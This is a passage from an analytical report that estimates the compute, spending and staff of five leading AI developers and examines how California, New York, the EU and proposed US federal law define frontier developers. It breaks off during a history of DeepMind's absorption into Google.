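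A second method gives nearly the same answer. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which at typical rental prices would pay for about 1.64 million H100e by the end of the year. The main uncertainty is whether OpenAI's 1.9 GW power figure covers computing equipment alone, which Epoch AI thinks is 90% likely. If the figure also includes cooling and other building systems, OpenAI may have had little more than 1 million H100e.

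The evidence on Anthropic is weaker because the main figure comes from a competitor. OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, and OpenAI has a reason to make a rival look small to them. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. It also assumes that about half of Anthropic's power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide less compute per megawatt than the newest Nvidia chips, and estimates Anthropic's total compute at 1.19 million H100e.

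Other evidence on Anthropic's compute is mixed. Epoch AI estimates that one campus in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, held 470,000 H100e, so a total above 1 million for Anthropic is plausible. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion, 42% of OpenAI's, whereas the power figures suggest it was about 74% of OpenAI's size. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year or paid less per chip.

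The comparison also depends on who pays for the chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their clouds, and Epoch AI counts the chips that run it toward Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for them. It excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers, because OpenAI doesn't pay for those. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by as much as a quarter, to about 2.2 million H100e.

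### Google DeepMind's share of Google's chips

Google doesn't publish how much compute Google DeepMind uses, so Epoch AI starts with all of Google's chips and works down.

1. Google owned about 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025. Roughly three quarters of it was TPUs, the chips that Google designs itself, and the rest was Nvidia chips.
2. About 69% of those chips were running. The others were in transit, in storage or awaiting installation. That leaves 3.42 million H100e.
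3. Half of the running compute served Google Cloud, and half served Google's other businesses.
4. Google DeepMind accounted for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half. Its share of the whole was therefore 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%.
5. Taking 46% of 3.42 million gives 1.58 million H100e, allowing for rounding.

Epoch AI counts the chips that run Gemini as part of Google DeepMind's compute, so that compute appears in both the cloud and internal halves. Business customers use Gemini through Google Cloud, while research, the consumer chatbot and the AI summaries in Google Search run on the internal side.

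Only the 50-50 split comes from Google. Its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said around half of the company's machine-learning compute went to the cloud business in 2025, though it's unclear whether she was measuring electricity, money or computing power. The size of the fleet is an estimate based on chipmakers' revenue and analysts' reports. The 69% comes from assuming that a chip goes into use between six weeks and six months after it's sold. Google was buying chips so fast that even a short delay left many of them idle.

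The 35% and the 57% are guesses, though Epoch AI gives reasons for them. It believes Google sold less AI to businesses than Anthropic or OpenAI did, and Anthropic needed fewer than 1 million H100e to serve all its customers. Gemini's business customers therefore probably used less than half of the cloud side.

For the internal half, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that training at Google DeepMind took about 40% of all Google's compute. That is hard to reconcile with Ashkenazi's figure. If half of the compute went to the cloud business and 40% to training, only 10% would remain for the consumer chatbot, search, advertising and everything else. Google's advertising business is about as large as Meta's, and choosing what to show people probably takes around half of Meta's chips. A share of 57% is a compromise between SemiAnalysis's estimate and the needs of Google's other services.

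Small changes in these guesses alter the ranking. If Google DeepMind had used 67% of the internal half instead of 57%, it would have had as much compute as OpenAI. At the low end of Epoch AI's ranges, with 20% of the cloud half and 40% of the internal half, it would have had about 1 million H100e, less than Anthropic's median estimate. At the high end, with 60% and 80%, it would have had 2.4 million and a clear lead.

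Alphabet's accounts provide a partial check. The expense line "Alphabet-level activities", which Alphabet says consists mainly of shared AI research and development, came to $16.8 billion in 2025, up from $10.5 billion in 2024. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, so the two companies were probably spending similar amounts.

Google gets more compute for its money because it designs its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI estimates that each H100e costs Google less than $1 an hour, or less than $8,760 a year. By the end of 2025, Alphabet's expense line was running at $17–22 billion a year. If half of that went on compute, it would pay for at least a million H100e for research alone, which Epoch AI thinks may be too high. The line also includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy, and Alphabet doesn't say how much of it goes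 on compute. This spending makes a very low compute figure for Google DeepMind less likely, but it doesn't show whether the lab had more than OpenAI.

The estimate for Meta has the same weakness. Meta was running about 1.72 million H100e of its own, and Epoch AI assigns 52% of that and a small amount of rented compute to Meta Superintelligence Labs. The 52% rests partly on offhand remarks in a podcast, and Epoch AI calls its range "vibe-sy". SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval of the five because SpaceX, as a listed company, has published details of its two large data centres near Memphis, Colossus 1 and 2.

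### Counting the parent company's whole fleet

Google comes first by a wide margin if a list-maker counts everything the parent company has running. Meta also moves slightly ahead of OpenAI.

| Company | Used by its lab | Used by the whole company | All running chips, including those for cloud customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.58 million H100e | 2.3 million | 3.42 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 1.8 million | 1.8 million |
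| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.74 million | 1.74 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 1.19 million | 1.19 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.62 million | 0.62 million |

The last column double-counts the chips Anthropic rents from Google, which appear in both Google's 3.42 million and Anthropic's 1.19 million. Epoch AI doesn't estimate how many there were, but its assumptions imply fewer than about 650,000 H100e. That is how much of Anthropic's total came from chips other than Trainium2, and Anthropic rented some of those from Amazon.

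If Google DeepMind used 35% of the cloud half, Google Cloud's outside customers used the other 65%, or about 1.1 million H100e. Subtracting that leaves the 2.3 million in the middle column, of which 1.58 million is for Google DeepMind and about 0.7 million is for the rest of Google.

The first column is the right one for comparing labs, because it covers the chips that train and run their models. The middle column shows roughly how much compute Google could give its lab without breaking contracts with customers, though this would hurt search and advertising.

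In 2026, chip ownership became an even poorer guide to how much compute a developer can use. Anthropic has committed to spending about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Google itself agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX from October 2026 for $920 million a month. These equal about 280,000 H100s in computing power (H100e), so the price is around $4.50 per H100e per hour, more than four times what Epoch AI estimates Google's own TPUs cost. Google would be unlikely to pay that much if it had chips to spare.

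### How old the estimates are

Epoch AI's figures describe December 2025, so by December 2026 they are a year out of date. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. At that rate, SpaceXAI, which ranked fifth, would reach OpenAI's first-place December 2025 level in nine months.

Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much compute as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The third-quarter shipments equaled more than half of all the TPU compute Google owned at the end of 2025. Some of these chips may be for Anthropic, which planned to buy large numbers of TPUs in 2026.

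SpaceXAI's position has changed the most visibly. By mid-2026, SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e at its Colossus sites. Anthropic had rented around 300,000 of them, which left 1.1 million for SpaceXAI. Google's rental reduces that to about 800,000 unless SpaceX adds chips, and Epoch AI expects it to add many by early 2027.

In May, Epoch AI reported that some forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. It thought this implied another year of roughly fourfold growth in compute. Epoch hasn't published a similar update for Google DeepMind or Meta Superintelligence Labs, so a ranking of all five developers for December 2026 would be even less certain than the table for 2025. The more recent evidence is mainly financial.

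### Spending and revenue

Anthropic has had to publish its accounts because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for July to September, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from what it told investors, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Landymore (2026), *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports OpenAI's operating loss.

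| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Spending on compute | nearly $10 billion | about $12.5 billion, if it spends its 2026 budget evenly |

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in testimony cited by Epoch AI that the company's compute budget for 2026 was $50 billion, about three times the 2025 figure. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. If it spends the same amount in the fourth quarter as in the third, its total for the year will be about $29 billion, or 58% of OpenAI's budget, up from 42% in 2025. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

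Comparing OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending may overstate Anthropic's compute relative to OpenAI's. About half of Anthropic's third-quarter compute spending, $5 billion, went to capacity under short-term commitments, which Anthropic says cost significantly more than its long-term ones.

Anthropic and OpenAI also use their compute differently. Most of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). OpenAI divided its compute about equally between the two in 2025. If those proportions still hold, the companies are closer in their compute spending on R&D than in their total compute spending.

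Revenue also needs adjusting, because Anthropic counts the full price when a cloud company sells access to Claude, then records the cloud company's cut as a cost. When Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models, OpenAI counted only its own 20% share, and it has received no share of these sales since April 2026. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced that its annualized revenue had passed $30 billion. OpenAI estimated that about $8 billion of this would not count as revenue under OpenAI's accounting rules. Reducing Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by the same proportion would leave about $12.5 billion, still more than OpenAI's.

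Annualised figures, which project a short period over a whole year, are less reliable than quarterly ones. In October, OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, which Landymore says was $20 billion below what it had told investors a month earlier. Net losses can also mislead. Anthropic's was $23.3 billion in the third quarter, but most of that was an accounting charge for the increased value of its convertible notes (debt that can turn into shares), so its operating loss is a better guide to what the company costs to run.

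Both companies can pay for much larger models, but they depend on outside money in different ways. Anthropic nearly covers its costs and had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. It has promised to spend about $895.4 billion in the years to 2045, mostly on compute. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of this is due by the end of September 2027. Anthropic could pay that amount from the funds it has available, but paying the rest depends on its revenue continuing to grow.

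OpenAI needs investors sooner because it loses more than it earns. It was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off listing its shares until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

Leases that have not started commit a developer to spending but don't yet give it compute, so a comparison of current resources should leave them out. They are still good evidence of what a lab expects to have in a few years. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that by the end of June Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of such leases, while it spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of the year.

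Lenders have so far been willing to fund construction well before the revenue arrives. In November 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in American data centres. Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt linked to the plan, and lenders agreed to much of it before Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly in 2026. A lab without a wealthy parent company can therefore keep up as long as investors believe it will grow.

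### What the parent companies spend

Alphabet and Meta, the parent companies of Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, can pay for data centres largely out of profits. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the large cloud companies' expected capital spending on AI at nearly $700 billion for the year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counted $156.1 billion in the first quarter, up from $140.6 billion in the previous quarter. By October, Alphabet was planning to spend up to $205 billion in 2026 and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune.

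Alphabet's $205 billion and Anthropic's $29 billion are not directly comparable. Alphabet's figure is capital spending on buildings and equipment that last for years, while Anthropic's is mostly one year's rent for computing. Alphabet also builds for its customers, and it told investors that just over half of its machine-learning compute would go to its cloud business in 2026. Anthropic is one of those customers, so both figures include some of the same chips, which Google buys and Anthropic rents.

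The "Alphabet-level activities" line is a closer match for a lab's budget, and it reached $5.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a rate of about $22 billion a year. That is less than Anthropic or OpenAI now spends on compute alone, but the line excludes much of the cost of running Gemini for users, and Google pays less for each chip. Epoch AI notes that capital spending now takes up most of the big cloud companies' operating profits, so even Google has to choose between its lab, its customers and its other products.

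### Research staff

Staff numbers are the weakest of the three measures. Estimates of OpenAI's headcount from press reports and market-research firms differ by about a factor of two. Counts based on press reports show OpenAI's workforce growing about 1.7-fold a year and Anthropic's about threefold, but these include salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of job postings, but only for OpenAI and Anthropic.

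Financial accounts are also of limited use for comparing staff costs. Epoch AI could separate staff costs from other spending at two Chinese developers, Minimax and Z.ai, but not at Anthropic. Alphabet's accounts combine the salaries of its AI researchers with the cost of their chips.

A larger research team isn't necessarily a stronger one. In 2025, Meta spent $15 billion on a deal to bring in the head of the data company Scale AI, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised the new lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher". A lab that spends heavily on a small number of researchers and their compute will look weak in a comparison of headcount. AI agents make headcount even less meaningful, because some of a lab's research capacity now comes from its chips. Epoch AI found in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling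 about every month.

### Whether resources can earn a developer a place

Six developers qualified, or probably did, by coming within three months of the best model during the past year. Five of them are Epoch AI's five labs, and the sixth is Moonshot. Counting developers by compute as well as capability would therefore add nobody to the list, and counting them by compute alone would remove Moonshot. The two groups match closely partly because Epoch AI began its selection with the leading US developers.

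Chip ownership would be a worse test because it would count Microsoft and Amazon as frontier developers. Their own labs appear much less advanced than Google's and Meta's, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

Resources are more useful for deciding how long a developer should stay on the list after its models fall behind. Google had the chips and profits to train a successor to Gemini 3.1 Pro, so there was good reason to keep it on the list through its poor summer. There would be less reason to keep a small lab that had the same scores but couldn't pay for another large training run. SpaceXAI is the hardest to judge this way because its parent, SpaceX, is building data centres quickly and renting much of the capacity to SpaceXAI's rivals. Its chances depend more on how much of Colossus 2 SpaceX keeps for Grok than on how large Colossus 2 becomes.

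## Which developers the law covers

Laws use fixed numbers instead of these estimates. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act all identify models by their training compute. The two state laws also sort developers by revenue, including that of other companies in the same group. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI almost certainly fall under all three laws. Moonshot probably falls only under the EU law, although its Kimi K3 was about five weeks behind the best model. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the think tank AEI.

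### California and New York

California's governor approved *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It deals with foundation models, which are AI models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. As the law firm Goodwin (2025) explains, a foundation model counts as a "frontier model" when its training takes more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

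The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies later. A model can therefore cross the threshold months after its release. The definition doesn't mention experiments or abandoned runs, so a lab could use several times 10^26 operations in a year without training a frontier model.

A "frontier developer" is a person or company that has itself trained, or begun to train, such a model using that much compute. A company doesn't become one by lightly adapting someone else's very large model.

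The second test is size: a frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, according to DLA Piper (2025), another law firm. Large developers have to publish a safety framework. Smaller ones have lighter duties, such as publishing a report on each new frontier model. The test does not consider profit, valuation or money raised from investors. Because it uses the previous year's revenues, a start-up that had revenues of $100 million in 2025 and $5 billion in 2026 becomes large only in January 2027.

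New York's final law is close to California's. The RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed on 19 December 2025 covered a model only if it used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended act follows California on which models it covers, so it includes a model that passes 10^26 operations for $80 million, which the original act would not have covered.

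The amendment also changed the definition of a large developer from one based on compute to one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* gives the revenue figure, which is again $500 million. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

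### The European threshold

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models and puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk when the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission's guidelines also count compute used to generate synthetic training data, which the Californian definition doesn't mention.

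A provider must notify the Commission when a model passes the threshold, but it may contest the presumption that the model belongs in the class. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance because of its benchmark results or number of users. Whether the act applies doesn't depend on revenue.

The tenfold difference between the California and European thresholds matters most for Moonshot. Kimi K2 is below both. Kimi K3 is probably below California's, but its pre-training would reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations after about 16 trillion tokens. K3 therefore passes that threshold if Moonshot trained it on even slightly more text than K2, or if reinforcement learning supplied the remaining computation.

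### Parents, subsidiaries and investors

Under SB 53, a developer's affiliates are the companies that control it, the companies it controls, and the companies that share a controlling owner with it, whether directly or indirectly. Alphabet's revenue therefore counts towards Google's AI work, whichever company in the group employs the researchers, and SpaceX's revenue counts towards SpaceXAI. New York has adopted the same approach.

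It is less clear whether investors count as affiliates. The law firm Steptoe says affiliates potentially include major investors. That seems right for an investor that can direct the company, but a minority stake alone wouldn't usually amount to control. The question hardly matters for Anthropic or OpenAI, because each earns far more than $500 million by itself. But a start-up with no product and one very rich backer could face the heavier duties if that backer counts as an affiliate.

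EU law instead covers the "provider" of a model, which is whoever develops it, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. If a subsidiary trains a model for its parent and the parent sells it under the parent's brand, the parent is the provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts another developer's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For Kimi K2, that threshold would be about 10^24 operations.

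Google is the signatory for Gemini. The Commission's list of companies that have signed its code of practice names Google but not Google DeepMind or Alphabet. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that Google announced its decision to sign in a company blog post.

That is decent evidence of who answers to regulators for Gemini, but weak evidence of how independent the lab is, because the result under the laws is the same either way. If Google DeepMind is a division, the company it belongs to is the developer. If a separate subsidiary employs some of its researchers and trains the model, SB 53 adds Alphabet's revenue to the subsidiary's, so the subsidiary is still "large".

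### The same model from two developers

Suppose a start-up trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It has spent $1.2 billion on development, has earned $40 million in the past three years and has no controlling owner. California law classes it as a frontier developer but not a large one, and New York law will do the same from January. Once it offers the model in Europe, it is the provider of a model with systemic risk under European law and has the same class of duties as OpenAI.

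Suppose a 60-person subsidiary that has never sold anything trains an identical model, and its parent company has $300 billion in annual revenue. Both states count the subsidiary as a large frontier developer because they add its parent's revenue to its own. In Europe the result is the same as for the start-up, except that the parent may be the provider, depending on whose name is on the product.

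So the American laws separate these two developers by wealth, though their models are equally capable and equally dangerous. The distinction is sensible because writing and maintaining a safety framework costs money. But the $500 million test is irrelevant to a list of frontier developers, so a list that borrows from California's law should use its definition of "frontier developer" rather than "large frontier developer".

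### Who has signed the European code

The Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the act. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed all of it. They include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and ServiceNow. The other 14 are Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Writer, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Pleias, Linagora, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. SpaceXAI, still listed as xAI, signed only the safety chapter and called the code's copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". Bertuzzi (2025) reported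 in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign. No Chinese developer is on the list.

Of the six developers that came within three months of the best model during the past year, three signed in full, one signed in part and two did not sign. Most of the other signatories are far from the frontier. For example, Black Forest Labs makes image generators and Fastweb is an Italian telecoms company.

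Not signing doesn't exempt a company from the law. Meta has to show compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The FAQ also says that companies with no systemic-risk models, and no plans to build one, can still sign the safety chapter, so even signing that chapter doesn't prove that a company has a very capable model.

### Who belongs to the Frontier Model Forum

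The Frontier Model Forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Here too, Google is the member rather than its lab, DeepMind. Amazon and Meta joined the four founders in May 2024, and the Forum's news page shows no new members since.

Membership in the Frontier Model Forum is good evidence that a company is rich, technically competent and willing to work with its rivals on safety. It doesn't prove that the company trains frontier models itself, because deploying them at scale is enough to qualify, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). SpaceXAI's absence shows nothing about Grok, because companies that never applied are also missing from the member list.

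### Whom the new proposals would cover

Several American proposals from 2026 would change which developers are covered. The most comprehensive is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Representative Lori Trahan among the sponsors. It keeps the 10^26 threshold and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it, as California does. It also sorts developers into tiers by what they and their affiliates earned and spent over the previous 36 months.

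| Tier in the July text | Gross revenue over 36 months | Spending on AI development over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | no minimum | no minimum |
| Large | above $50 million | at least $1 billion |
| Very large | above $5 billion | at least $10 billion |

A developer must pass both tests to move up a tier. The start-up in the example has spent $1.2 billion, but its $40 million in revenue is below the floor, so it would stay in the lowest tier. Another $11 million in sales would make it a "large" developer. OpenAI and Google would be "very large" developers, and Anthropic and Meta probably would be too. Only developers in the top tier would have to pay a licensed outside verifier to assess their safety measures continuously, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

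The July text defines an affiliate as a company that controls another, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this definition excludes a parent that owns its lab directly. That is probably a drafting mistake, since the tiers make little sense unless they count the parents' money, but a court would have to start from the wording.

According to Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of an updated version of the bill on 19 November and said the full text would follow. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the update as setting a federal floor, whereas the July bill would have displaced the state laws on frontier safety. Until the new text appears, the July figures are the latest in statutory language. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the original bill as pending in the House Energy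 and Commerce Committee.

Federal testing before release remains voluntary. Your AI Reference (2026), a news digest, reports that President Trump signed an order in early June setting up voluntary reviews of frontier models. The order covers only developers that agree to take part, so it can't be used to list the frontier developers.

California may act first. A report commissioned by Governor Newsom and published on 18 November called for independent monitors inside labs and the power to order emergency shutdowns. Bills were introduced on 7 December. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the bills, explains that one of them, AB 1, would lower SB 53's threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. That would match the European threshold and probably bring in Kimi K3. California's threshold stays at 10^26 until the legislature passes AB 1.

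### What a legal definition is worth to a list-maker

The main advantage of a legal definition is its stability. Google's position under SB 53 did not change in 2026, while its place in the capability rankings fell and recovered. The thresholds are also public, and nobody can accuse someone compiling a list of having chosen them to favour a particular developer.

There is much less public information about which developers meet SB 53's test than about the test itself. The law doesn't produce an official list of frontier developers, and companies seldom publish their training compute. Outsiders have to rely on estimates, and Epoch AI's rougher ones are often too uncertain to show whether a model is above or below the threshold. The July FRONTIER Act would create a public registry, but only for developers large enough to have to register.

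Fixed thresholds also become outdated quickly. Assuming the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, a model just over California's threshold in mid-2026 was about a year behind the largest models in compute, and one just over the European threshold was about two and a half years behind. At that rate, a model just over California's threshold would be three years behind by mid-2028.

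Kimi K3 shows the opposite failure. A developer that keeps getting more capability out of its compute, as Moonshot says it has, can stay near the top while remaining below a fixed threshold. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 covers more such models, but also more developers that are well behind. No single threshold avoids both errors, so a capability list should record legal coverage in a separate column and not require it for inclusion.

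The laws differ in how easily officials can correct their coverage. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, but the legislature has to adopt them. Under the July FRONTIER Act, regulators could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so they would have no way to add an efficient newcomer, though they could remove developers that had fallen behind. The European Commission can designate a single model below the threshold, so the EU's definition is the only one of these that can cover a model like Kimi K3 based on its capabilities.

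## How DeepMind became part of Google

DeepMind has belonged to Google since 2014, but for nine years it still chose its own research and trained its own language models. It lost that freedom in stages. Google refused to give the lab a separate legal structure in 2021, merged it with a second AI lab in 2023, and replaced its chief executive with a senior vice president in August 2026. Over the same years the lab took over more of Google's AI work, including the Gemini app, and its leaders now have far more influence over what Google sells than they did in 2014.

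### The purchase and the ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. Google confirmed in January 2014 that it had bought the company but did not disclose the price. *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) cites the first press reports, which put the price between $400 million and $500 million. Later accounts give higher figures. The Next Web reports £400 million and Reuters' *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* (2026) around $650 million, which were nearly equal at the exchange rate of early 2014.

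The sale gave Google control of DeepMind, and the founders wanted a check on that control. Google promised to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology. Google didn't publish the members' names or powers, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the board could block anything.

For years Google seems to have used its right sparingly. Hassabis kept running the lab from London, and three people familiar with the effort told Reuters that he made winning a Nobel Prize a business objective. He shared one in 2024 for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Insiders also said he worked against projects that could have brought Alphabet new revenue, though his allies at Google denied that he neglected the business. Alphabet's accounts listed DeepMind among its "Other Bets", a category for investments with less immediate impact.

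### The attempt to leave

The founders still wanted more distance from Google. Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded Reid Hoffman, LinkedIn's co-founder, to pledge $1 billion towards making DeepMind independent again, and lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let DeepMind leave. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) takes this account from Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis.

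They also proposed the kind of legal structure that nonprofit groups use. They reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build, according to people familiar with the plans. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* quotes the Wall Street Journal report of May 2021 that made the talks public.

Google had called off the talks about DeepMind's independence the month before. It reportedly objected that a nonprofit structure made no sense given how much money it had put into DeepMind. Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort was over, and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its applications.

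The proposed spin-out would have ended Google's ownership of DeepMind, while the nonprofit-style structure might have left Google paying for the research without full control over it. Google refused and kept both ownership and control. The new board didn't change that, since executives of the parent company provide little independent oversight of it.

Hoffman's $1 billion wouldn't have kept DeepMind independent for long. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, a rate at which $1 billion lasts about nine days. An independent DeepMind would have needed to raise money repeatedly, as OpenAI does. Hassabis has since told Axios that he feels no immediate pressure to rush into things like advertising.

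### Two labs under one owner

Before 2023, observers counted two AI labs at Google because DeepMind and Google Brain were training large language models separately. Google Brain was a US team that Google engineer Jeff Dean co-founded in 2011. It was part of the Google Research division, which had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) reports that people inside the company typically saw DeepMind as the group whose ideas might have no direct use in products. The Next Web describes the two teams as internal rivals.

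Google Brain's models included LaMDA, built for conversation, and the much larger PaLM. DeepMind had Gopher and Chinchilla. Chinchilla and PaLM came out about a week apart in spring 2022, and the two teams had used their compute very differently.

| Model | Team | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP |
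| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| PaLM | Google Brain | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

The last column uses the rule of six operations per parameter per token. This gives 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion for Chinchilla and 6 × 540 billion × 780 billion for PaLM, which is 4.3 times as much as Chinchilla.

DeepMind had trained more than 400 smaller models to find out whether a fixed amount of compute is better used on a bigger model or on more text. It concluded that model size and training text should grow together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, it trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on almost five times as much text, using roughly the same compute. Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tasks.

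By that rule, PaLM was far too big for the amount of text it was trained on. With 20 tokens for each of N parameters, training compute is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N². Setting this equal to PaLM's 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP gives about 145 billion parameters and 2.9 trillion tokens, so PaLM had nearly four times as many parameters as DeepMind's rule gives for that compute. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, PaLM scored about 69% and Chinchilla about 68%. PaLM's lead was larger on some other tests, but training it took over four times as much compute as training Chinchilla.

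Google Brain had presumably settled on PaLM's size before DeepMind's result was available. Even so, a single lab with one plan for its compute would be unlikely to have built two flagship models on such different assumptions and released them a week apart. Judging by their choice of models, it was right to count Google Brain and DeepMind as two labs in 2022, but one company was paying for both and could end the duplication whenever it wanted.

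### The 2023 merger

OpenAI's ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, gave Google a reason to do so. ChatGPT was built on the transformer, which Google had developed, and Google's management reportedly declared a "code red" over the threat to its search business. Alphabet changed its accounts first, saying in February 2023 that it would move DeepMind out of "Other Bets" and into corporate costs because other parts of the group were now using its technology.

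On 20 April, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, merged DeepMind and the Brain team into a unit called Google DeepMind. As Pichai and Hassabis explained in *Google DeepMind*, Hassabis became the unit's chief executive and took charge of developing Google's most capable general AI systems. Dean became Google's chief scientist, with a role in both Google DeepMind and Google Research, and reported to Pichai. His first project, a series of multimodal models that handle images or sound as well as text, became Gemini.

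Google Research continued without the Brain team. It kept its work on algorithms, privacy and security, quantum computing, health, climate and responsible AI, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, became its head.

Pichai described Dean's new role as "elevated". Two people familiar with the matter told Alba and Love that Dean was moving out of management and would no longer oversee large teams. Both descriptions can be true, since a chief scientist can have influence with the chief executive while managing few people.

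DeepMind's founder thus came out of the merger in charge of his former rivals, and Jeremy Hunt, then the British finance minister, welcomed a merged unit "based in the UK". But the decision to merge appears to have been Pichai's. Hassabis (2023) wrote to staff that "Sundar is announcing" the new unit, though this is weak evidence because Pichai would probably have announced the merger whoever had proposed it. The failed talks of 2021 are better evidence, since they suggest that DeepMind's founders had wanted more independence from Google.

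### More of Google moves into the lab

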